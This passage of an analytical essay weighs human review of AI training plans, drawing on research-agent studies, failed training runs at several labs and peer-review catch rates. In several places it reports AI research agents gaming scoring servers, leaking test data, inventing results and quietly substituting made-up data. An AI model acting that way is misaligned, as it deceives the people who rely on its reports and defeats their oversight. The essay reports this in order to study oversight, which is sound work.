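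Results also varied a great deal between attempts at the same task. On one task, Claude Code's three attempts averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and one zero would give. Whether an attempt goes wrong therefore depends on chance as well as on the task and the agent, so one success gives a company only limited evidence that the agent will do the same job well again.

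### Where agents do better

Agents do much better when they can measure their own progress. The most striking example is the Anthropic experiment in which agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two researchers closed 23% (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to train a stronger model using only a weaker model's labels. They ran experiments separately, shared findings and code, and could submit answers to a scoring server as often as they liked.

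A bad idea scored badly, so the agents could drop it without judging their own reasoning. They had no such score in the shadow evaluations, which may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately chose a problem with a single, objective measure of success, which made it unusually well suited to automation. The 97% is also the best result from 800 hours of attempts, so it shows what agents can achieve when they are free to fail many times rather than how often an individual experiment is sound.

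The best method also worked on new kinds of data, closing 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding. The second-best closed 75% on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they implemented it poorly for the larger model, and they tried only one method. Still, this situation matters for a training plan because the small-scale result was genuine and nobody had made a coding error, yet a large run that relied on it would probably have gained nothing.

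The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weaker model. On the coding data, one agent ran the programs against tests to find out which were correct. The team noticed and disqualified these entries. Limiting the number of submissions did not stop such tricks unless the limit was extremely tight, because the agents used their submissions more carefully.

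More recent work is more encouraging about transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving general ability, and the best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But Anthropic cautions that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they would be of little use if the next stage of a large run erased them.

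Kirgis and colleagues mention two other successes. Prime Intellect's agents beat the company's human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. OpenAI's example is closer to real model development than any of the benchmarks, but it isn't in the 81-page document released with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is hard to know how much people corrected along the way.

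Ordinary programming falls somewhere in between. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, 49.1%, which means roughly half of its changes would not have been merged as written. The share with a serious fault must be lower, because a maintainer can also reject working code that is hard to read or doesn't suit the project.

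### Crashes, silent faults and wrong questions

A plan is likely to go ahead only if the results behind it look good, which rules out many of the mistakes described above. When estimating p, it helps to divide the mistakes into crashes, silent faults and wrong questions.

A crash stops a run at once, for example because the program runs out of memory, a file is missing, or a number overflows. Crashes were once the most obvious weakness of AI research agents. When Beel and colleagues evaluated the AI Scientist, an early system from the company Sakana, in 2025, 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. In 2026, 8% of Opus 4.8's runs had execution faults. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and definitions differ, but agents have clearly become much better at getting code to run. A crash in a small-scale test produces no result on which to base a large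 run. A crash in the large run itself wastes little computing time unless it comes near the end.

A silent fault lets the run finish but gives a wrong number. The zinc simulation, the broken neural network and the invented results are all silent faults, as are most cases in which the code differs from the stated method. So is leaking test data. Fei and colleagues found that agents had done this, or otherwise fitted their work to the scoring, in 10.1% of runs. Silent faults can lead directly to a costly launch because the output looks like a success.

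An agent may run a technically sound experiment that cannot answer the company's question. In the study by Fei and colleagues, 68.1% of runs used a measure that failed to reflect the goal of the research, and in 52.5% the experiment did not test the stated hypothesis. One task required an estimate of how much a risk factor raises the rate of heart disease over time. The agent simulated only whether patients had the disease, not when they got it, so its data could not give the answer. The equivalent in AI development would be choosing a training recipe by its score on short questions when the successor model is supposed to work alone for days.

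Silent faults and wrong questions sometimes make a result look worse than it is. One agent in the same study tried to train a robot to pick up objects by a method whose inventors reported success rates of 82 to 91%. To save computing, the agent shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of 139. The robot succeeded 0% of the time, and the agent declared the hypothesis false. An AI company relying on this result would have dropped the idea and lost any gains from it, but would not have wasted a large run. The same is true of the TabPFN agent's claim that a model's inner workings are no help. Only faults that make a change look better than it is, or that enter the plan later, count towards p.

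So p is lower than the rate of mistakes in small experiments would suggest. But choosing the best-looking results raises it again. Suppose agents test 100 changes to a training recipe. Ten of them help, and the tests show it. Of the 90 that don't help, 5 (under 6%) appear to help because of bugs in their tests. The team now has 15 promising changes, and a third of them are false successes. If it picks five of the 15 at random for the large run, there is a 92% chance that at least one is a false success.

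If other checks then remove each false success with a probability of 90%, the chance that one gets into the plan falls to about 21%. If they remove it with a probability of 95%, the chance is about 11%. The threshold in the earlier example was 17%, so a modest difference in the quality of the other checks could decide whether a human review saves time. (Not every false success would spoil a run, of course. A change that does nothing also does little harm.)

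### Why none of these figures is p

In these studies, researchers measured agents' work before the other checks a company would apply, and mostly on problems that have little to do with large training runs. At a leading company, other agents, engineers and automated checks would review a plan for such a run, and people still decide which results to trust. The company also has tested code to start from, whereas the agents in the studies often built everything from scratch.

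The shadow evaluations probably overstate p by a wide margin. The questions were unusually open, the papers were held to a top conference's standard, and the agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Much of the work behind a training plan is improving a known score, which agents do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

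The failure counts from the 800 runs are too high for similar reasons, and the judge's quota inflates them further. Some of the runs also used weaker models that a leading company would not use for important work. But the counts may be too low for bugs that only show up in a large system, because a project that an agent finishes in four hours has far fewer places where a bug could go unnoticed than software that trains a model across thousands of chips.

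FIRE-Bench overstates p because its models are old and because it counts any disagreement with the original paper against the agent. On the other hand, it includes only papers with public data and experiments that could run within a day on modest hardware, and training plans have neither advantage. The AI Scientist's 42% is old and mostly reflects crashes, so it has almost no bearing on p today.

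The 97% from Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, makes agents' mistakes look rarer than they are. The experiment had a scoring server that gave an answer within hours, which few decisions in a training plan have, and the headline figure leaves out the failed attempts. FrontierCode 2.0 could overstate or understate the rate of serious mistakes. Maintainers reject some changes for reasons that would not matter in a training run, but they might also accept a change with a silent fault, because they judge whether the code is good, not whether an experiment built on it will give the right answer.

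Outsiders can't easily measure how often AI research agents make serious mistakes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. These are public research systems, and companies disclose much less about how they train their best models.

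This evidence is consistent with a value of p from a few per cent to well above 17%. The higher end is more plausible for a plan that combines many changes which agents have tested on their own, and the lower end for one that repeats a familiar recipe with more data. A company could narrow the range by counting the large runs in its own records that it had to stop, repeat or reinterpret because of something in the plan. That count would be too low because it would leave out faults that nobody noticed.

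## What a flawed large training run costs

Even a rare fault can justify a review if each bad run wastes enough time. In the invented example, the bad run wasted 45 days. Public figures from 2026 suggest that repeating a whole run would take a leading company about a month, though some well-documented faults wasted far less time.

### The price of a day

A cluster of 100,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour costs 100,000 × 24 × $2.50, or $6 million, a day. Both inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration. Anthropic filed papers for a share offering on 26 October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, or about $49 million a day. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the third-quarter figure at nearly $10 billion,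 or almost $109 million a day, which would pay for 18 of the illustrative clusters.

Much of this computing serves customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users. If Anthropic does the same, it spends about $54 million a day on research, including the large runs and the experiments that lead up to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute during one week in July. On these rough assumptions, that comes to $6.5 million a day.

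The number of arithmetic operations is a better starting point for estimating the cost of a single run. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user relays company statements that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including the later training with rewards. (A commenter there notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.) An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes that companies achieve 40% of that maximum. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours. It costs $174 million at $2.50 per chip-hour and lasts 29 days on 100,000 chips.

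So if nobody noticed a fault until the end of such a run, L would be 29 days plus the time needed to diagnose it. With L at 29 days and the example's other numbers unchanged, review would save time only if more than 28% of plans were faulty, compared with a threshold of 17% in the example.

The wasted computing would cost about as much as Anthropic spends on computing in a day and a half. The delay could easily cost more. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, or $90 million a day. If releasing a new model a month late reduced revenue by 10% for that month, the company would lose about $260 million.

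A rich company can shorten the delay by repeating the run on more chips, but only up to a point. At each training step, the chips split a batch of text between them, and more chips usually means a bigger batch. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk about training models at Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) explains that beyond a critical batch size, the speed-up levels off and training becomes less stable. The team can also split the model across more chips, but that requires more communication between chips.

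### A rare crash in GPT-4.5

Hundreds of people worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI over about two years. Some of them discussed the training run publicly in April 2025. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-generated notes on the discussion, quotes their account of one bug.

The run crashed every hundred or every thousand steps, rarely enough that the engineers could have dismissed the crashes. It also had other symptoms that seemed to have different causes. The team voted on the most likely explanation, and the correct one got the fewest votes. The bug was in the sum function of PyTorch, the open-source library on which OpenAI had built its training software. OpenAI mostly used its own fast code and relied on PyTorch only for a few operations where speed hardly mattered. One of those operations ran a part of PyTorch that most users never use. An engineer found the bug by reading through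 the possible paths in the code, and fixing it eliminated all the symptoms.

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the bug also produced wrong results without an error message. If so, the crashes helped by giving the engineers a reason to look for it.

Engineers found this bug by reading code, but only after problems appeared during the run. Before launch, someone reviewing the plan, or even all of OpenAI's own code, would have seen an ordinary instruction to add up some numbers. A small-scale test might have revealed the bug if it ran the same rare code path as often. At one crash per thousand steps, a trial of 50 steps has a 5% chance of crashing at least once, and a trial of 3,000 steps has a 95% chance. To find the bug, the team would still have had to investigate a single crash instead of blaming a bad chip.

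OpenAI's engineers also said that they almost always launch with unresolved problems, because fixing everything first would delay the run unreasonably. Some changes they made during the GPT-4.5 run helped more than they had expected. A reviewer who rejected every plan with a known bug would have blocked that run. A reviewer helps more by judging which problems the team can fix during the run.

*Meta Superintelligence*, a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), describes another problem with GPT-4.5. OpenAI measured progress partly by how well the model predicted the company's internal code, which was supposed to be absent from the training data. The model seemed to be generalising much better, but partway through the run the team realised that some of the internal code was a copy of public code, which the model had memorised. In the April discussion,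 OpenAI's staff still called the internal code their best test, so the copied part may have been small. A search for duplicates before launch could have found the copied code. This mistake would not damage the model, but it could lead a team to keep a change that didn't work.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in 2025 but never released it. The model had 2 trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token (a word or part of one). Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens using 32,000 GPUs.

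*Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the usual formula for the number of operations in a training run, 6 × parameters × tokens. Each parameter takes part in two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and four more when the software works out how to improve the model. For Behemoth, 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion is about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the same assumptions as before, these would take roughly 47 days on Meta's cluster and cost roughly $90 million. Dylan Patel and colleagues report that Meta was then typically offering the researchers it was poaching $200 million each over four years, so by this estimate the computing for Behemoth cost less than half of one such offer.

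Meta has not confirmed the analysts' explanation of what went wrong, which concerns the model's attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier tokens to predict the next. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so twice as much text takes about four times as much work. To reduce this work on long texts, Meta divided them into chunks and, in most layers, let tokens attend only to others in the same chunk. In those layers, splitting 32,000 tokens into four chunks cuts the comparisons to about a quarter, but it leaves the first token of each chunk with no earlier text to draw on. A few layers still covered the whole text, which the analysts think was not enough. A model that reasons step by step needs its earlier steps, and its reasoning can easily run longer than one chunk.

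Anyone who read the design could have seen where the chunks ended. Finding out whether those boundaries would hurt reasoning required tests on long text, which the analysts believe Meta lacked. They concede the flaw may seem obvious only in hindsight.

The next possible cause is how the model divided work between its experts. Experts are sub-networks within a layer, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them. If the router picks the best experts for each token, some experts get too much work and others too little. Meta began with expert choice, in which each expert instead takes the tokens that score highest for it. This gives every expert the same amount of work, which keeps the chips busy.

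During training, expert choice can give the model information about later words that it won't have in use. Suppose an expert can take two of the four tokens in a short sentence, and their scores are 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7. It takes the second and the fourth. If the fourth had scored 0.5, the expert would have taken the first instead. So the way the model processes the first token depends on the fourth, which doesn't exist yet when the model is writing.

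Dwarkesh Patel repeats a rumour that this leak explains Llama 4's disappointing quality, though he admits he doesn't fully understand why such a small deviation would matter so much. Dylan Patel and colleagues put more weight on Meta's decision to respond by switching, partway through the run, to the common method of letting tokens choose experts. The analysts say the switch left Behemoth meaningfully worse than a model trained that way from the start. Both explanations could be right.

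During the run, Meta also switched from public collections of web pages to pages from its own crawler, but the team struggled to clean the new data and remove duplicates because it had never tried the process at that scale. Finally, the team made some design changes to the model without proper ablations, which are tests that remove one change to see what it contributes. The missing ablations would have been the easiest fault for a reviewer to spot, because the reviewer would only have had to check whether the plan included those results.

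Meta never released Behemoth, but it trained two smaller models, Maverick and Scout, partly to imitate it, and released both. Because Meta recovered something from the run, L was somewhat less than the full 47 days.

### Dropped tokens and vanishing sums

In his notes, Dwarkesh Patel also relays two stories about other companies that he heard from someone he doesn't name. Neither story is publicly confirmed, but the mechanisms in them are real.

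The first concerns Google's Gemini 2 Pro. The router picks experts for each token, but each expert can take only a fixed number of tokens and drops the lowest-scoring ones if too many arrive. This avoids the extra computation of padding every expert's batch to the size of the largest. But a token late in the text can push out an earlier one, which leaks information about the future, as expert choice does.

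A reviewer who knew to look for such leaks could find either of them in the design. An engineer can also test for them by changing the last word of a passage and checking whether the model's predictions for the earlier words change. Those predictions should stay the same. The test takes little compute because a very small model is enough.

The second story is about GPT-4, whose training was supposedly slow and at first went wrong because the software added numbers in a format with too few digits. Each chip works on part of a batch and calculates gradients, which indicate how to adjust the weights. The chips then add their gradients together. In the format called FP16, a computer can store every whole number up to 2,048, but above that only every second one. If the total has reached 2,048 and the computer adds 1, the result lies halfway between two numbers it can store, and it rounds back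 down to 2,048. Adding 1 ten thousand times therefore gives 2,048, about a fifth of the right answer. (The notes say the total sticks at 1,024, but FP16 can still count in ones there.)

Real gradients mix positive and negative numbers, so the error is less regular, but small contributions still disappear whenever the running total is much larger than they are. Keeping the total in a format with more digits fixes this. A reviewer could have seen the format in the code, but would have needed to know how many numbers the software would add. A test on eight chips would probably have shown no problem, because the total would not have grown large enough relative to each contribution. An engineer could have simulated the full sum on one machine in seconds, but would have had to suspect the problem first.

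### Two failures at Argonne

Foreman gives a first-hand account of failures at a public laboratory. His team tried to train an 80-billion-parameter model on 512 nodes, the separate machines that make up a supercomputer. They tested several optimizers, and three of the attempts failed after 5, 9 and 14 steps. In each, the gradients overflowed while the prediction error still looked normal. The longest attempt used about 6,100 node-hours, or roughly 12 hours on all 512 nodes.

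Foreman traces the failure to the number format combined with the width of the model's layers. The first optimizer to fail, mano, had looked the safest in short trials. Starting with much smaller steps and limiting gradient size fixed the problem. A reader of the plan might have recommended both precautions, but would probably not have predicted the overflow. Preventing a failure that took 12 hours could not save enough time to justify a three-day review.

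Foreman's results with a model of 2 billion parameters are more worrying. In a trial of 1,000 steps, Muon had the lowest prediction error of the four optimizers he compared. In a real run with batches 128 times as large, it became unstable after about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly a quarter of what the finished model used. The trial had covered less than a thousandth of that amount. Foreman advises retuning an optimizer at the final batch size instead of extrapolating from a small one, but retuning wouldn't reveal an instability that takes a trillion tokens to develop.

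### What a reviewer could have seen before launch

The table gives the earliest stage at which someone could reasonably have noticed each fault. These are judgements made with hindsight.

| Run | Fault | Evidence | Where it was first visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | Attention confined to chunks | Belief of Dylan Patel and colleagues | Design |
| Behemoth | Expert choice, then a switch during the run | Same, plus a rumour | Design |
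| Behemoth | Changes included without ablations | Belief of Dylan Patel and colleagues | Design |
| Gemini 2 Pro | Later tokens push out earlier ones | Second-hand | Design |
| GPT-4 | Sums in a format with too few digits | Second-hand | Design, including the code |
| GPT-4.5 | Test code copied from public code | Report by Dylan Patel and colleagues | Small-scale test (a search for duplicates) |
| Behemoth | Badly cleaned data from a new crawler | Belief of Dylan Patel and colleagues | Small-scale test |
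| GPT-4.5 | Rare bug in PyTorch's sum | OpenAI's engineers | Full scale, or possibly a long trial |
| Argonne, 80 billion parameters | Gradients overflow | Foreman | Full scale, within 14 steps |
| Argonne, 2 billion parameters | Muon becomes unstable | Foreman | Full scale, after 1.1 trillion tokens |

Half of these faults were visible in the design, which suggests that human sign-off could help. But the developers have confirmed only the last three, all of which appeared at full scale. The list may overstate the share of design faults, because outsiders and unnamed insiders may prefer to blame a bad decision, which makes a better story than an obscure bug. It could also understate that share, because it omits faults that reviewers caught before a run. If a reviewer at OpenAI stopped a plan last year because of a leak in the routing, for example, outsiders would not have heard of a failed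 run.

A visible fault may also go unrecognised. Meta's engineers presumably knew that expert choice had drawbacks, since Google had introduced it in 2022, and accepted them in return for speed. Another reviewer might have made the same choice. The catch rate, meaning how often people recognise faults in front of them, is a separate question.

Dwarkesh Patel asked his source whether training runs fail in a handful of ways that a company could learn to avoid one by one. The source thought not, because new problems keep appearing at each new scale, even among those involving number formats. If that is right, a checklist of past faults will help most with a run that resembles earlier ones.

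### Small biases that add up

The informant also stressed that combining compute multipliers takes discipline. Several changes can each contain an error too small to notice on its own. Random errors partly cancel, but errors in the same direction add up.

Suppose a team combines 20 changes, each with a flaw that makes training 0.5% less efficient. Small-scale test results vary by about 1% between runs, so nobody notices the flaws. Together they reduce efficiency to 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%, of what it should be. A run that should take 29 days takes 32 and costs about $18 million more. If the errors were random, each as likely to help as to hurt, their combined effect would typically be only about 2% in either direction.

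A flaw in a training run can be hard to notice. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, Daniel Han of Unsloth, a company that repairs the code of open models, described a well-documented mistake in how training software averages prediction errors. To save memory, the software often processes a batch in groups. Suppose one group has 100 tokens with an average error of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 4. The true average is 3.8, but averaging the two group averages gives 3, because it counts each token in the small group nine times as heavily as one in the large group. Training still works and the error still falls, but the model learns too much from short passages.

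Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. One program generates the model's answers and another updates the weights. Because of tiny numerical differences between the two programs, the second updates a slightly different model from the one that produced the answers. Dwarkesh Patel's source said this bias matters a great deal for the best training, although a customer using the first program would never notice it.

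Repeating every small test 16 times would reduce the 1% variation to 0.25%, enough to suggest a flaw of 0.5%, but for 20 changes that means 320 tests of the new versions alone. Testing the whole combination at once takes fewer tests. A shortfall of 9.5% is easy to see against a variation of 1%, provided the flaws already cause that shortfall at the smaller size and the team knows what result to expect. The team can then remove the changes a few at a time to find the cause.

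Human review could help here, because the person or agent who tested one change may never look at the other 19. Some of this review already happens. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Anthropic researcher says that useful experimental results go to the people who decide on the large runs, to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute. It may be enough for a reviewer at that point to require a trial of the complete recipe before the run starts, without finding the flaw in each change.

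### Hardware failures

Most interruptions to a large run have nothing to do with the plan. Meta's training run for Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, about one every three hours, according to figures Foreman collected. The system recovered from 99% of them automatically. An earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, trained on about 1,000 GPUs for two months, and the team had to restart it manually 35 times and swap out more than 100 machines.

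When thousands of machines work in lockstep, one failure can stop them all. If each machine fails once a year, a job on 16,000 machines will fail about 44 times a day. Some hardware errors don't stop the run. soumith.ch's *How to train a model on 10k H100 GPUs?* (2024) describes bits of memory that flip at random and can make the prediction error rise sharply for no apparent reason.

Human sign-off can't prevent any of this, and the 419 failures don't belong in p or L. At most, a reviewer could check that the plan provides for recovery. Foreman's team reserves 522 nodes to train on 512, which leaves ten spares. On a Friday night in May 2026, one of its runs stopped producing output after step 37. A monitoring program waited 30 minutes, stopped the run and restarted it on a different set of nodes without waking anyone. The system also stops retrying after two attempts that fail to complete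 a single step, because that usually means a mistake in the settings, which restarting won't fix.

Frequent hardware failures make software bugs harder to find. When a run stops every few hours anyway, one more crash attracts little attention. OpenAI had to build tools to distinguish crashes caused by broken hardware from those caused by software bugs.

### Checkpoints and early stopping

In deciding how often to save a checkpoint, the team has to balance the time spent saving against the work repeated after a crash. At Argonne, saving a model with 20 billion parameters paused training for about 24 seconds, so saving every 12 minutes would take 3.3% of the running time. If the run crashed every three hours, the team would repeat an average of 6 minutes' work each time, which is another 3.3%. Foreman recommends choosing the interval at which the time spent saving and the time spent repeating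 work are about equal.

Older checkpoints are worth keeping too. If Meta had kept one from just before it changed Behemoth's data, it could have gone back to it weeks later. Storing them is cheap compared with $90 million of computing. Argonne's checkpoints take 232 gigabytes for 20 billion parameters, so at the same rate one for Behemoth would take about 23 terabytes, and 47 daily copies would take about 1.1 petabytes.

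If a fault is present from the first step, the team can limit the waste only by stopping early, and to do that it needs a forecast of how the run should be going. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a model's loss (its prediction error) can forecast its strength after the first stage of training. If the loss at 10% of a 29-day run is clearly worse than small-scale tests predicted, the team can stop after three days.

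But many alarms are false. OpenAI's staff said that when the GPT-4.5 run looked really bad, it was fine about half the time. Stopping can still make sense at those odds. If an investigation takes one day and ignoring a real fault wastes ten, carrying on wastes an average of five days. The team can often do better by investigating a copy of the latest checkpoint on other chips while the run continues.

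Early stopping works badly when a fault makes the loss or a test score look better than it should. A model that receives hints about later words will predict them more accurately in training, and a model that has memorised the test code will score well on it. A team that stops only for bad results would let both runs finish. Behemoth's chunks might instead have escaped notice because most words are fairly easy to predict from the text just before them. The damage would show only when the model had to reason at length, which it learns mainly in the second stage of training, after the company has paid for the first.

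## What human reviewers catch and miss

Reviewers save time only when they catch errors. The invented example assumed that they catch 40%. Measured catch rates in medicine, economics, software and AI-run science range from under 1% to 82%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the reviewers read, how long they had, and what kind of mistake they were looking for.

### Three human gates in economics

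The experiment that comes closest to testing human sign-off is from economics. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out complete empirical studies on four datasets about health and population, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In one version the agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked alone. In the other, a person had to approve the research question, then the method for telling cause from correlation, and finally the paper. Three experts who didn't know which version they were grading found critical failures in 72% of the runs without human approval and 16% of the runs with it.

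The gates don't explain all of the improvement, because the second version also used fixed code instead of the model for data handling and statistics. Zhu and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes in 80 further runs on two of the datasets. The table shows the share of runs that failed.

| | No human gates | Human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes its own data code | 70% | 45% |
| Fixed data code | 35% | 20% |

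The gates alone removed 36% of failures in the first row and 43% in the second. Fixing the code removed more, 50% without gates and 56% with them. But each cell had only 20 runs. Across both rows, failures fell from 21 in 40 runs without gates to 13 in 40 with them, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the gates had no effect.

The result measures something slightly different from a catch rate, although it seems to support one of about 40%. A person who steers the agents towards a better question prevents a failure without catching an error. In the main experiment, the gates also came with AI approval agents, which may have contributed to the result. And Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person refused to approve it because of a design flaw. That makes sense for a journal, which can decline to publish, but an AI company still needs a working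 plan, so it has to spend time fixing the flaw.

This way of counting probably explains why, in the main results, only 16 of the 100 runs with gates counted as failures even though the experts judged the method not credible in 35. If people stopped the other 19 or more, the gates caught over half of the bad methods.

In one of those runs, the agents compared rural and urban residents to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China had affected inflammation. The fixed code showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, which invalidates the comparison. Early AI drafts played this down, and the person at the last gate refused to approve the paper. Software found the fault, and the person insisted that it mattered. But the refusal came after the agents had done all the work. In AI development, this would be like rejecting a finished model, which saves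 none of the computing. Only the first two gates resemble sign-off before a run.

Economics is also an imperfect stand-in for AI research. Economists usually can't rerun history, so they spend much of a review asking whether the data can show cause and effect. An AI team can test this directly by training two models that differ in one change. Of the 72 failures without gates, 15 were problems with showing cause and effect, and 21 were invented references or facts, which would rarely spoil a training run. Another 18 were conclusions or statements that didn't match the results, and AI researchers can make a similar mistake when they misread small-scale tests. Only one was a data-processing or execution failure, so we can learn more from the experiment about wrong questions and unsupported conclusions than about bugs.

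### What the reviewer gets to read

Much of what goes wrong in a project leaves no trace in the final report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four pitfalls in the work of two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2:

- Inappropriate benchmark selection means testing a method on datasets where a high score comes easily.
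- Data leakage means letting test data into training.
- Metric misuse means reporting the measures that flatter a result instead of those that fit the goal.
- Post-hoc selection bias means trying many variants and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. They planted the rarer problems by hand. An AI classifier then judged every project, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

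| Pitfall | Share caught from the paper | Share caught with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 67% | 87% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 76% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 32% | 67% |
| All four | 47% | 78% |

With only the paper, the classifier also raised a false alarm on 44% of the sound projects, so it was barely doing better than a coin. With logs and code, false alarms fell to 30%. (*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites somewhat higher accuracy for the study, 53.7% from the paper and 81.5% with the other material, against 51.4% and 74.0% in the 2025 version.)

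The classifier was a small model from 2025, not a person, so none of these percentages is a value of c. But people are also limited by what a paper reveals. In another test, Luo and colleagues deliberately gave 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels, so that no honest method should score much above 80% or 70%. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had often swapped the supplied data for a smaller sample or for data it had made up, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. A reader who had only the paper wouldn't have known about the wrong labels, so a score of 100% would have looked excellent rather than impossible.

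Missing ablations, the tests that show what each change contributes, looked like the easiest fault to spot in the plan for Meta's Behemoth model. But when an agent's report does include ablation results, a reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether the agent ran the tests or invented the results, a point *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) makes about AI reviewers.

Giving reviewers the code doesn't solve the problem if they have no time to read it. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted 36 errors in a paper describing an AI agent's work on protein mutations, and gave eight people an hour to review it. Four of them had the paper and the code. Together they reported 21 problems, but only one matched a planted error, an average of 0.25 per person, or under 1% of the 36. The other four also had the agent's saved records and an AI tool for questioning them,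 and found an average of 3.5 planted errors, or about 10%.

The test included only eight people, and it was harsh. Some of the planted errors may have been detectable only from the agent's logs, which the first group didn't have, and some of the 20 unmatched findings may have been real problems that nobody planted. Still, an hour is a realistic time for a busy person to spend on a long report. At the pace of the Lucent code inspections described earlier, a reviewer would get through about 45 lines in that hour. Queen and colleagues say that checking an agent's project by hand can mean reading tens of thousands of lines.

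Many reviewers never open the code. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of published papers. One scientist said of a coding mistake that undermined a paper's core data that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 data-analysis projects. The human reviewers often overlooked implementation errors and invalid inference methods, but were better than the AI reviewers at judging what the statistics meant and whether the analysis made sense for its subject.

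### Results that look wrong

A reviewer can sometimes catch a bug without reading any code, by noticing a strange number in the results. *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (Reiter, 2025) recommends spending an hour or two looking at samples of the data, the model's outputs and the evaluation results. Reiter took part in a project that tried to reproduce experiments from five papers on language technology, and all five had bugs, reporting errors or similar problems. In one case, two different systems had exactly the same score. That seemed unlikely, so the team investigated and found a bug in the software that prepared the outputs for scoring.

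Reviewers can also catch errors by noticing that a score is suspiciously high. When a student showed Reiter a simple model that got 100% on a difficult task, he suspected that the model had been exposed to the test data. Some problems are obvious as soon as someone looks at the raw data. Another of his students, who was thinking of entering a research competition, read some of the training data and found that much of it made no sense. She and Reiter agreed that the competition wasn't worth her time. Review can speed up research in this way, since a short look at the data saved her a whole project.

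The Amazon run that began with far too high a loss and the simulated healthy cell with far too little zinc, both described earlier, would have been good candidates for this kind of check. To catch either fault, a reviewer needs to know roughly what the number should be, and a person who has watched many training runs often does.

Reiter doesn't count the bugs that such checks miss, so his account gives no catch rate. It also doesn't help with bugs that produce plausible numbers. If a bug makes a useless change look 2% better, no one will find the result odd.

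### Planted errors in medical papers

The best measurements of human catch rates come from medical journals, which have tested their reviewers by planting mistakes in papers. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or asking reviewers to sign their reports did not change how many weaknesses they found.

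Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, did the same with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, who each received three papers with nine major errors apiece. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 errors in the three papers, or 29 to 33%. In a third experiment, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% missed that the results didn't support the conclusions. Unsupported conclusions are the closest of these errors to a misread small-scale test.

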